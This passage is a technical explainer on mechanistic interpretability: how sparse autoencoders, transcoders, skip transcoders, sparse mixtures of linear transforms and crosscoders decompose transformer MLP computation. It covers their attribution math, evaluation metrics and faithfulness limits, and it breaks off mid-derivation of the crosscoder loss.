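# Decompositions shaped to a network's computation: transcoders, crosscoders and bilinear layers

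## What a decomposition can be fitted to: activations or the computation between them

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out, from a neural network's internals, how it turns its input into its output. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The numbers in between come from training rather than design, and they have no labels.

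Researchers try to break a network's activations, the numbers it computes, into parts that a person can read. The standard tool, the sparse autoencoder, expresses the activations at one point in the network as a sum of a few recurring patterns. A newer family of methods instead fits its parts to the map from the numbers that enter a layer to the numbers that leave it. Researchers still disagree about whether this gives a truer account of the network, and much of the disagreement is about what "truer" should mean and how to measure it.

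### The residual stream and the MLP

At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as a vector representing the token, and every layer adds its output to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that layers read from through a linear map.

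Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, and it is the part that the methods here mostly try to explain. If $x$ is the residual stream just before the MLP, the stream just after it is $x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$, leaving aside a normalisation step. In its plain form the MLP is a linear map, a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately, and a second linear map:

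$$y = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each hidden number $\sigma(\cdot)_i$ is a neuron. Its row of $W_{\text{in}}$ determines which inputs activate it, and its column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the vector it adds to the output. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues.

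Many recent models instead use a gated MLP, where each neuron's activation is a product $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, with $g_i$ and $u_i$ each a linear function of the input $x$. Because $u_i$ can have either sign, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each neuron as two units.

### Why neurons are awkward parts

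Neurons are a ready-made way to divide a network into parts, and some are readable. For example, researchers have found single neurons in small language models that respond to French text. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so listing them explains little.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this is French") than it has dimensions to store them in. Suppose each feature has a direction $w_i$ and the activation vector is the sum $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. A space of $m$ dimensions holds at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than $m$ features, some of their directions overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up traces of others.

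This is tolerable if features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two on-or-off features stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers $f_2$, except when both are on and cancel out. If each is on independently with probability $p$, the share of each feature's variance recovered is $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is about 99% at $p = 0.01$. A linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are. So an activation vector can hold a good deal of information that only a nonlinear decoder exploiting sparsity can recover.

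Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. If two features each align with one of two neurons, rotating the features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but the features stay perpendicular and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions and whether a decoder can recover them, rather than by the behaviour of single neurons.

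### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the feature directions without knowing in advance what they are. It takes an activation vector $h$, computes a much longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds $h$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent (many papers say "feature", which begs the question of whether the network has any such feature). Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the latent's encoder vector and sets when it is active. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction in proportion to $z_i$. Training minimises

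$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

over a large sample of text. The first term rewards accuracy; the second, the sum of the latents' activations, pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and simply keeps the $K$ largest latents on each token.

The researcher chooses where $h$ comes from. On the residual stream, an SAE describes everything accumulated up to that depth. At the MLP's input it describes what the MLP receives, and at the MLP's output it describes only what that MLP adds. Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, covers three sites in every layer of the two smaller models. The researcher also chooses the number of latents, so a dictionary with 30 million latents is not evidence that a network has 30 million features.

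### What is present, and how it got there

An SAE describes the features at one site in a network. Training one SAE before an MLP and another after it gives two sets of features but leaves the MLP itself unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives this as the motive for transcoders.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the difficulty with an example. Suppose a latent before the MLP responds to Polish surnames, and an experiment on one prompt shows that it is important for activating some latent after the MLP. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether there are prompts where the Polish latent is active and the later one is inactive. Taking the derivative of the later latent with respect to the earlier one doesn't help much,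 because the derivative passes through the MLP and changes as different inputs activate different sets of neurons. Going through the neurons one by one is also impractical, because a typical SAE latent is a dense combination of a great many of them. Averaging over many prompts gives a general figure but loses what happened on any particular prompt.

A layer with one input and one output is enough to separate the inventory from the computation. Let it compute the absolute value, $y = |x|$, with two neurons:

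$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

An SAE trained on $y$ can reconstruct it perfectly with a single latent, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$, and a decoder weight of 1, because $y$ is never negative. This latent fully describes the output, but it has the same value for $x = 3$ and $x = -3$.

One latent is not enough to predict $y$ from $x$. Its prediction has the form $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+b)+d$, which is flat on one side of a threshold and slopes one way on the other, so it cannot fall and then rise as $|x|$ does. The prediction needs two latents, one for positive $x$ and one for negative $x$, which both write the same output. The two descriptions are equally sparse, since each has at most one latent active at a time. The prediction needs the extra latent because two different input conditions lead to the same output, and the SAE cannot distinguish these conditions because it is fitted only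 to $y$.

The SAE's single latent correctly describes what later layers can read from $y$, and a second would be a nuisance for that purpose. Explaining how the layer works requires both latents.

### Three ways of fitting the form to the computation

The most direct fix is to change the training target. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

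Another option is to let latents span layers, since a computation can continue past the layer where it begins. Crosscoders are the general case, and their causal versions read from one layer and write to that layer and later ones. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies this to MLPs. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing*, a study of an 18-layer language model, replaces all the model's MLPs with a CLT to graph the computation on a given prompt.

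In a bilinear layer, each neuron is the gated neuron above without $\sigma$, so it computes $g_i u_i$, a product of two linear functions. The layer's output is therefore a quadratic function of its input, and a researcher can calculate the coefficients from the weights without training an imitation of the layer. This analysis is exact, but it applies only to models built with bilinear layers, whereas a transcoder is an approximation that works on existing models.

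### The yardsticks

All of these methods need scoring, and the same handful of measures recurs throughout the literature.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Lower is sparser, and a person has fewer parts to look at.

Reconstruction error measures how far the dictionary's output $\hat y$ lies from its target $y$. The usual form is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|y-\bar y\|^2}$$

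where $\bar y$ is the mean of $y$. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. Normalised squared error (NMSE) is the same idea, and papers vary in what they divide by. A comparison between two dictionaries requires a common target. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, gets one by training its SAEs on the MLP's output, so that SAE and transcoder errors lie in the same space. The tasks still differ in kind: the SAE compresses a vector it already has, and the transcoder has to compute that vector from something else.

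Replacement error measures how replacing the MLP with the transcoder changes the model's predictions. Dunefsky and colleagues calculate it as the increase in cross-entropy loss (how badly the model predicts the next token) on a large body of text. Others use the KL divergence between the original and modified models' next-token probabilities, which also captures changes that don't affect the loss. Some papers instead report "loss recovered", a percentage that compares the increase in loss with the increase from deleting the activation. These percentages cannot be compared across papers, because some delete the activation by setting it to zero and others by setting it to its mean.

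Automated interpretability scores measure how well a description in words fits a latent. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses a version of the detection test. A language model writes a description from the texts that activate a unit most strongly, then uses only that description to sort 20 new examples into those where the unit is active and those where it is silent. Half are of each kind, so guessing scores 0.5. In fuzzing, a finer-grained test, some tokens in the examples are highlighted, and the language model judges whether the latent is active on them. Both tests give high scores to latents that are easy to describe, a weak property that even partly random SAEs can have. Shi and colleagues report a control experiment in which researchers froze or nearly froze part of an SAE's weights at their random starting values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored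 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

The Jacobian is the matrix of a layer's first derivatives, $J_{ij} = \partial y_i/\partial x_j$, which measure how much output $i$ moves when input $j$ moves slightly. For a ReLU layer, it is a sum over the active neurons of the outer product of each neuron's output and input vectors. A transcoder's Jacobian has the same form, with latents in place of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare the two matrices by their cosine similarity, which they call Jacobian alignment. It is 1 when the matrices are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he labels very preliminary, argues that the Jacobian is natural to compare because it ignores irrelevant differences in the weights, such as the order of the neurons. He does not expect or want a perfect match on a real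 model, since superposition should add small components to the Jacobian that belong to no active feature.

### Why a good score on one measure does not carry over

Reconstruction error weights each direction by how much it varies, while replacement error weights it by how much the rest of the model depends on it. For example, an MLP output might have two independent components, one with variance 99 that no later layer uses and one with variance 1 that determines which of two words the model predicts next. A dictionary that captures only the first component has an FVU of 0.01 but loses the information needed to choose between the two words. A dictionary that captures only the second has a replacement error of zero, even though its FVU is 0.99.

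Real models show milder versions of this. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that devoted 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction, even though scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained on the model's predictions as well as on later activations used two. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the MLP's own most active neurons, after a trained linear correction, reconstructed the MLP's output considerably less accurately than transcoders did (higher FVU) but changed the model's predictions less (lower KL divergence).

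Even if both errors are low, the dictionary might get the right output by a different algorithm from the network's, as two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods. Olah calls agreement on the algorithm mechanistic faithfulness. He argues that researchers, himself included, underestimated at the time how much more this mattered once they moved from SAEs to transcoders. A transcoder models a computation, so it can be wrong about how the layer works. An SAE models a representation, and its latents describe a vector, so an awkward choice of latents makes the computation hard to follow without making the description of the vector false.

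His demonstration uses the absolute-value layer again, now with many inputs and outputs $y_i = |x_i|$. On random, sparse inputs, a transcoder finds the two correct latents per coordinate. But when he makes 5% of the training data copies of a single point $p$, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder acquires a new latent that activates on $p$ and writes $p$. The layer has no corresponding mechanism, since it treats every coordinate separately and has memorised no data. The transcoder learns the extra latent because the sparsity penalty favours representing $p$ with one active latent instead of the three correct ones.

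These measures can be worked out by hand for an idealised version. Let the memorising latent be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, with decoder $p$ and no other latent active at $p$. The transcoder's output at $p$ is exactly right, so reconstruction and replacement error there are zero. L0 improves from 3 to 1. A description such as "active on this one repeated input" would probably do well on a detection test. Only the Jacobian reveals the memorisation. In the true layer, a small change in $x_1$ changes only $y_1$, so the Jacobian on the first three coordinates is the identity matrix. In the transcoder, the same change moves all three outputs equally, so every entry is 1. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

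This matters because two mechanisms that agree on ordinary text can differ on unusual inputs, where researchers would most like to rely on the explanation. A per-layer transcoder must match the model's activations after every layer and has only one nonlinear step in which to diverge from the model's computation, which Olah thinks considerably limits the problem. CLTs lose some of this protection because their latents also write to layers after the one where they read. In a toy model with a known mechanism, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows CLTs replacing a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that has the same behaviour.

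Shi and colleagues treat "functional substitution", where the replacement preserves the model's behaviour, as a separate claim from mechanistic faithfulness. For faithfulness, they ask that an account predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Jacobian alignment is only a partial check on faithfulness, because it covers just small changes around the tested inputs.

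## Transcoders: what follows from their equations

A transcoder is a small network with simple equations, so some of its properties follow from them alone. The most useful is that any two latents in different layers have a fixed connection strength, which a researcher can calculate from the weights without running the model. The main drawback is that a transcoder with few active latents responds to only a few directions of change in its input.

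### Architecture and loss

Dunefsky and colleagues made the first detailed study of transcoders, but they credit the idea to earlier proposals. Templeton and colleagues had suggested "predicting future activations" in January 2024, and Li, Marks and Mueller had included "MLP stretchers" in a code library in 2023. With $x$ as the MLP's input, the transcoder is

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

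and training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1$$

A transcoder differs from an SAE on the MLP's output only in that its encoder receives the MLP's input. Below, $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of latent $i$.

The transcoder has the same form as a plain ReLU MLP, but it is wider and fewer of its units are active at once. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 latents per dimension of the residual stream, whereas an MLP typically has four neurons per dimension. Their transcoders for GPT-2 small, which has a 768-dimensional stream, therefore had 24,576 latents.

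Halving a latent's encoder vector and bias while doubling its decoder vector halves the latent's share of the penalty in this loss without changing the output. *Circuit Tracing* prevents this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of the latent's decoder vector.

### Why the connection between two latents has a fixed weight

Take a latent in a later layer, with encoder vector $e'$ and bias $b'$. Its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(e'\cdot x' + b')$, where $x'$ is the residual stream at that layer. The number inside the ReLU is the latent's pre-activation. (Normalisation complicates this, as explained below.)

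Every layer adds its output to the stream, so $x'$ is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the attention layers and MLPs so far. The dot product of $e'$ with this sum is the sum of its dot products with the parts. An earlier MLP therefore contributes $e'\cdot\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ to the pre-activation. Putting the transcoder in place of that MLP and expanding gives

$$e'\cdot\mathrm{MLP}(x) \;\approx\; e'\cdot\mathrm{TC}(x) \;=\; \sum_i z_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e') \;+\; b_{\text{dec}}\cdot e'$$

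The last term is the same for every input. Latent $i$ of the earlier transcoder therefore contributes

$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the prompt}}\;\times\;\underbrace{(d_i\cdot e')}_{\text{input-invariant}}$$

This is the factorised attribution of Dunefsky and colleagues. To find out whether English surnames would activate a later latent as Polish surnames do, a researcher can compare the weights to it from the two surname latents, without finding a prompt for either. The two decoder vectors must be on the same scale for the comparison to work, because doubling a decoder vector and halving its latent's activation doubles the weight without changing the contribution.

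In an example with a two-dimensional stream, the later latent has encoder vector $(1, 0.5)$ and bias $-0.3$. Earlier latent A has decoder vector $(0.4, 0.4)$, so its connection weight is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$. Earlier latent B has decoder vector $(-0.3, 0.4)$, so its weight is $-0.3 + 0.2 = -0.1$.

| | A's activation | B's activation | A's contribution | B's contribution | Bias | Pre-activation | Later latent |
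|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 | active |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 | silent |

The weights are the same on both prompts and also apply to prompts that nobody has run. If only A and B contribute, the later latent is active when A exceeds about 1.33 with B at 5, or 0.5 with B at 0.

SAEs don't allow this calculation across an MLP. Suppose one SAE latent lies before the MLP, with activation $z_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and another lies after it, with activation $z_t$ and encoder vector $e_t$. The usual attribution multiplies the earlier latent's activation by the derivative of the later one. While the later latent is active, this is

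$$z_s\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial z_s} = z_s\; e_t^{\top} J(x)\, d_s$$

where $J(x)$ is the MLP's own Jacobian, which in a ReLU MLP changes whenever a neuron switches on or off. In the absolute-value layer $y = |x|$, the derivative of an SAE latent on $y$ with respect to $x$ is $+1$ at $x = 3$ and $-1$ at $x = -3$. Averaging the two gives zero, which wrongly suggests that the input doesn't matter. The transcoder for this layer has two latents with encoder weights $1$ and $-1$, and each writes to $y$ with weight 1 on every input.

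The transcoder still has thresholds, but they sit inside the latents, where a researcher can see whether each latent is active. The path from one latent to the next is linear. The same is true of the model's original neurons, where the weight between two neurons in different layers is the dot product of one's output vector with the other's input vector. *Circuit Tracing* notes that its methods also work with neurons in place of latents. So on this point the equations give transcoders an advantage over SAEs, but not over neurons. Any advantage over neurons has to come from the latents being sparser or easier to understand, which the equations don't guarantee.

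### Attention heads and de-embeddings

A latent can also influence a latent at a later token, through an attention head. The output of a head at token $t$ is

$$\sum_s A_{ts}\,W_{OV}\,x_s$$

where the attention score $A_{ts}$ is how much weight the head gives to token $s$, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information it moves. Latent $i$ at token $s$ therefore contributes

$$A_{ts}\; z_i(x_s)\; \big(d_i\cdot W_{OV}^{\top}e'\big)$$

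to the pre-activation of the later latent at token $t$. The vector $W_{OV}^{\top}e'$ plays the part of an encoder vector on the far side of the head. The last factor is again input-invariant, but the prompt now enters twice, through the latent's activation and through the attention score.

To trace a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one latent and find its strongest contributors, then find the strongest contributors to those. They keep only the top few at each step and continue back towards the token embeddings.

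The last step back leads to a useful special case. If $W_E$ is the matrix whose columns are the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, then

$$W_E^{\top}e_i$$

gives one number per token, which is how much that token's embedding contributes directly to latent $i$. Dunefsky and colleagues call this vector a de-embedding. For one latent in GPT-2 small's first layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish, so the latent probably responds to such surnames. The researchers reached this guess without running the model on any text.

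They then tested how much such information can reveal by trying to identify a latent in the ninth layer without reading the text that activates it. On one prompt, an important contributor was a latent in the seventh layer. Its strongest fixed connections came from first-layer latents whose de-embeddings were Eastern European surnames and English surnames, so it was probably a surname latent. Other paths led to an opening bracket, a year and a semicolon. The researchers guessed that the ninth-layer latent was active on semicolons inside academic citations, as in "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and found they were right when they checked the text. The test was only partly blind, because many first-layer latents respond to a single token and a list of the active ones reveals much of the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge this, and in six other case studies they did not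 allow themselves to use prompt-specific information about first-layer latents.

A de-embedding covers only the direct path from the token, so its highest-scoring tokens can fail to show what a latent detects. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and fitted a transcoder with 4,096 latents to its MLP. One latent is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in repetitive blocks of code. Yet its direct weight from the newline token is weakly positive and unremarkable, and its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. This is because attention provides similar input on newlines and on other whitespace in code, and the negative direct weights cancel that input for the other whitespace.

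### How far input-invariance holds

The derivation above replaced the MLP with its transcoder, so the fixed weights describe the original model only as well as the transcoder does. They also cover only direct connections between latents. A latent can also affect a later one through latents in the layers between them, each with its own threshold, so its total effect varies with the prompt.

Normalisation is a further complication. Before each MLP, GPT-2 and the other models that Dunefsky and colleagues studied apply LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is a linear step, and a researcher can absorb it into the encoder vector. The divisor $s$ depends on the whole stream, so the contribution is really

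$$\frac{z_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e')}{s(x')}$$

Dunefsky and colleagues treat the division as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the vector's length before and after normalisation. They cite earlier theoretical and empirical work to support this approximation.

All contributions to a latent at one token have the same divisor, so the approximation keeps their signs and order. It can still be wrong about whether the latent is active, because the bias is not divided. On the first prompt in the example, A and B together contribute 0.7, which outweighs the bias of $-0.3$. With the same activations and weights but a divisor of 2.5 instead of 1, they would contribute 0.28 and the latent would be inactive.

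*Circuit Tracing* instead fixes the divisor at its actual value on the prompt being studied. The contributions then add up exactly on that prompt, but the divisor has to be recomputed for any other prompt.

Both methods also hold the attention scores fixed. These scores depend on the residual stream, so a latent can affect the output by changing where a head attends, but the attribution omits this effect. For example, *Circuit Tracing* examines a model completing the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", where the prompt already contains the N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the resulting graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which their method doesn't explain.

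Even with perfect transcoders and no normalisation, large weights between latents can be meaningless. Each GPT-2 small transcoder has 24,576 latents, which read from and write to a space of only 768 dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors in that space typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, but there are some 600 million pairs of latents for every two layers, so some unrelated pairs will have much larger weights by chance. If two latents are never active on the same token, a positive weight connecting them directly at that token makes no difference, because the later latent is inactive whenever the earlier one is active. A negative weight may matter, because it may be what keeps the later latent inactive. Researchers call weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour interference weights.

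*Circuit Tracing* found many of them. Its researchers listed the largest weights of a latent that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected latents had no clear relation to games. They tried correcting the weights with statistics on which latents are active together. If $V_{ij}$ is the fixed weight from latent $i$ to latent $j$, the expected residual attribution is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i\,\mathbf{1}(z_j>0)\big]\,V_{ij}$$

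This is the average contribution of latent $i$, counting only tokens where latent $j$ is active. A second version, the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more importance to tokens where $j$ is strongly active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Both are zero for latents that are never active together. Ranking by TWERA gave the game latent many more sensible connections, but it also promoted some with extremely small weights, because the activation statistics outweighed the weights. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one latent always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero however important it is.

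These corrections need a large sample of text, so they lose part of the appeal of reading connections from the weights. Another option is to restrict the set of latents. *Circuit Tracing* found that most direct connections among the latents active on two-digit addition problems made sense without correction.

Turner and colleagues tested whether suspicious-looking weights are useless. Their tiny transformer has no normalisation, so they could write out about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. They measured how some of these weights affect the model's loss. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight connects two ordinary tokens, so the transcoder can't be the cause.

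Some large weights are informative. For example, a latent for Chinese text has large positive weights to the pieces of Chinese characters one would expect, and these weights improve the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues also found that removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit of cross-entropy when the logarithm is natural). But they estimate that tens of percent of all the weights are helpful, which leaves tens of millions to understand in a very small model. They think the remedy is a better set of units, because better filtering of the existing weights would not make the description much sparser. The fixed weights are therefore a good source of hypotheses about particular latents, but they are far from a readable description of how the whole network computes its output.

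### The rank limit

The sparsity that makes transcoders readable also limits how they can respond to changes in their input. A transcoder's Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i\,:\,z_i(x)>0} d_i\,e_i^{\top}$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix. It responds only to changes along $e_i$, and its output always points along $d_i$. With $K$ active latents, the sum has rank at most $K$.

One transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues trained, for the 410-million-parameter model Pythia-410M, had about 44 active latents on an average token. The residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, so on a token with 44 active latents there are at least 980 independent directions in which a sufficiently small change to the input has no effect on the transcoder's output. The MLP's Jacobian has the same form, but many more neurons contribute to it. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe this as a mismatch between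 a relatively high-rank map and a low-rank one in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*.

How much the mismatch matters depends on the MLP. Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be the singular values of the MLP's Jacobian, which measure how strongly it responds along its principal directions. The highest cosine similarity that any matrix of rank $K$ can have with it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_K^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}}$$

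If all 1,024 singular values were equal, 44 active latents could reach at most 0.21. If the largest 44 accounted for 90% of the sum of squares, the limit would be 0.95. The equations therefore guarantee that a limit exists, but finding its value requires measuring the singular values.

A transcoder can give the right output on a given token even if its Jacobian there has low rank, because the Jacobian describes only the response to small changes. But matching the output across many tokens can require many specialised latents, even for a layer that copies its input, $y = x$. If all 1,024 coordinates vary freely, no fixed set of 44 latents can reproduce the copy, because 44 decoder vectors span at most 44 dimensions. A dictionary that keeps few latents active therefore has to approximate it with ever more specialised latents.

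 Some of the missing rank may be harmless, because superposition may add small components to the MLP's Jacobian that belong to no active feature.

### Skip transcoders

Paulo and colleagues propose adding a linear path from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the encoder and decoder, and TopK replaces the sparsity penalty, as it does in SAEs. Training starts with $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and $b_2$ at the average MLP output, so the transcoder initially predicts that average for every input. With a 768-dimensional stream and 32,768 latents, $W_{\text{skip}}$ adds about 1% to the number of parameters.

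The Jacobian is now $W_{\text{skip}}$ plus the sum over active latents, so it can have full rank. Setting $W_{\text{skip}}$ to the identity matrix reproduces the copying layer without any active latents. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the skip path handles the linear part of the MLP, so the latents don't need to approximate it. In their experiments, adding the skip path reduced reconstruction error without lowering interpretability scores.

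But $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the same for every input, so it helps only with the part of the MLP's response that doesn't change between inputs. A skip transcoder's Jacobians at two inputs with $K$ active latents each still differ by a matrix of rank at most $2K$. For the absolute-value layer, with inputs spread evenly around zero, the best linear fit has a slope of zero, so the skip path contributes nothing.

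Fixed connection weights survive the change, because the new path is linear. If an earlier latent writes $d_i$ and a skip transcoder in a middle layer passes it on to a later latent, the additional contribution is

$$z_i(x)\,\big(e'^{\top}W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i\big)$$

again leaving normalisation aside. The cost is that $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a dense matrix with no labelled parts, so some of the layer's computation moves out of the readable latents. Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to future work. They expect skip transcoders to suit circuit analysis, but they did not test this.

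### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

A more radical remedy is to replace the latents with units of higher rank. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), describe a design from Anthropic that they call a MOLT:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x$$

The gate $\phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)$ determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly, much as an encoder does for a latent. An active latent always writes the same vector, whereas an active transform applies a matrix, $U_tV_t$, to the input. A single transform can therefore raise the Jacobian's rank by as much as the rank of its matrix. In the best-performing configuration, these ranks ranged from 32 to 512, with many small transforms and few large ones.

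Part of the motivation is that transcoders break simple computations into many tiny pieces. In earlier work on addition, Anthropic's researchers found latents for individual sums, such as one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to get a sum that ends in 5. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers geometrically, so a few simple transformations could compute these sums. A list of separate sums misses that structure, and covering every computation in a large model this way would take an enormous number of latents.

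On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLTs had much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same L0 and number of parameters. Even the smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On a smaller, 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also closer to the MLP's. Lindsey and colleagues call the work preliminary and say that poor tuning might explain why the transcoders stopped improving with scale. Comparing at equal L0 also favors MOLTs, because a matrix of rank 512 counts as one unit, the same as a latent that writes a single vector.

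MOLTs gain rank but lose the simple attribution between latents. A transform has no fixed decoder vector, so no single dot product connects one transform to the next. Lindsey and colleagues instead train SAEs before and after the layer and use the transforms to explain how features on one side become features on the other. For a source latent with decoder vector $d_s$ and a target latent with encoder vector $e'$, the weight through transform $t$ is $e'^{\top}U_tV_t\,d_s$, and the gate scales it on each prompt. The largest weights were hard to interpret, presumably because of interference again. Tracing individual prompts worked better and revealed some transforms with understandable roles. Others were less informative. Many connections ran through transforms active on common words such as "is", and a "France" transform connected a "France" latent to a "Paris" latent, which adds little to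 what the two latents already show.

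## Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders: features that span several layers

The transcoders described so far each cover one MLP. But the residual stream carries each layer's output forward to all later layers, so a feature that first appears at layer 3 may still be present at layer 15. If every layer has its own dictionary, that feature gets a separate latent in each one. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, proposes a single dictionary for several layers, called a crosscoder.

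They illustrate the problem with two features present in five consecutive layers. The MLPs in the third and fourth layers combine them into a third feature, which lasts through the fifth. Per-layer SAEs would need 13 latents, five for each of the original features and three for the new one. Most of the arrows in the resulting circuit diagram would only show that a feature is still present. An ideal crosscoder would need three latents, with the first two feeding the third.

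A second reason for combining layers is that several of them may build one feature together. Ignoring attention and normalisation, two successive MLPs add

$$\mathrm{MLP}_1(x) + \mathrm{MLP}_2\big(x + \mathrm{MLP}_1(x)\big)$$

to the stream. If the second MLP barely responds to what the first has just added, this is close to $\mathrm{MLP}_1(x) + \mathrm{MLP}_2(x)$, which is one wide MLP with the neurons of both. The model can then spread a feature over neurons in two layers, much as it can spread one over several neurons in the same layer. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition, and they expect it in models that have more layers than a computation has steps.

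The evidence that features persist across layers is less clear than the example suggests. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers. They expected each latent to switch on at some layer and stay active afterwards, but for a given token, individual latents were often active at only one layer. This may be because the SAE gives each latent the same direction at every layer, so a feature that persists but changes direction needs a new latent. A crosscoder gives each latent a separate decoder vector for each layer, so one latent can represent a feature that is active on the same tokens across layers, even if its direction changes.

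### The equations and the choice of penalty

Let $h^\ell$ be the activation vector at layer $\ell$. A crosscoder computes one set of latents from all the layers and uses it to reconstruct each of them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}h^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}z + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

If $d_i^\ell$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$, training minimises

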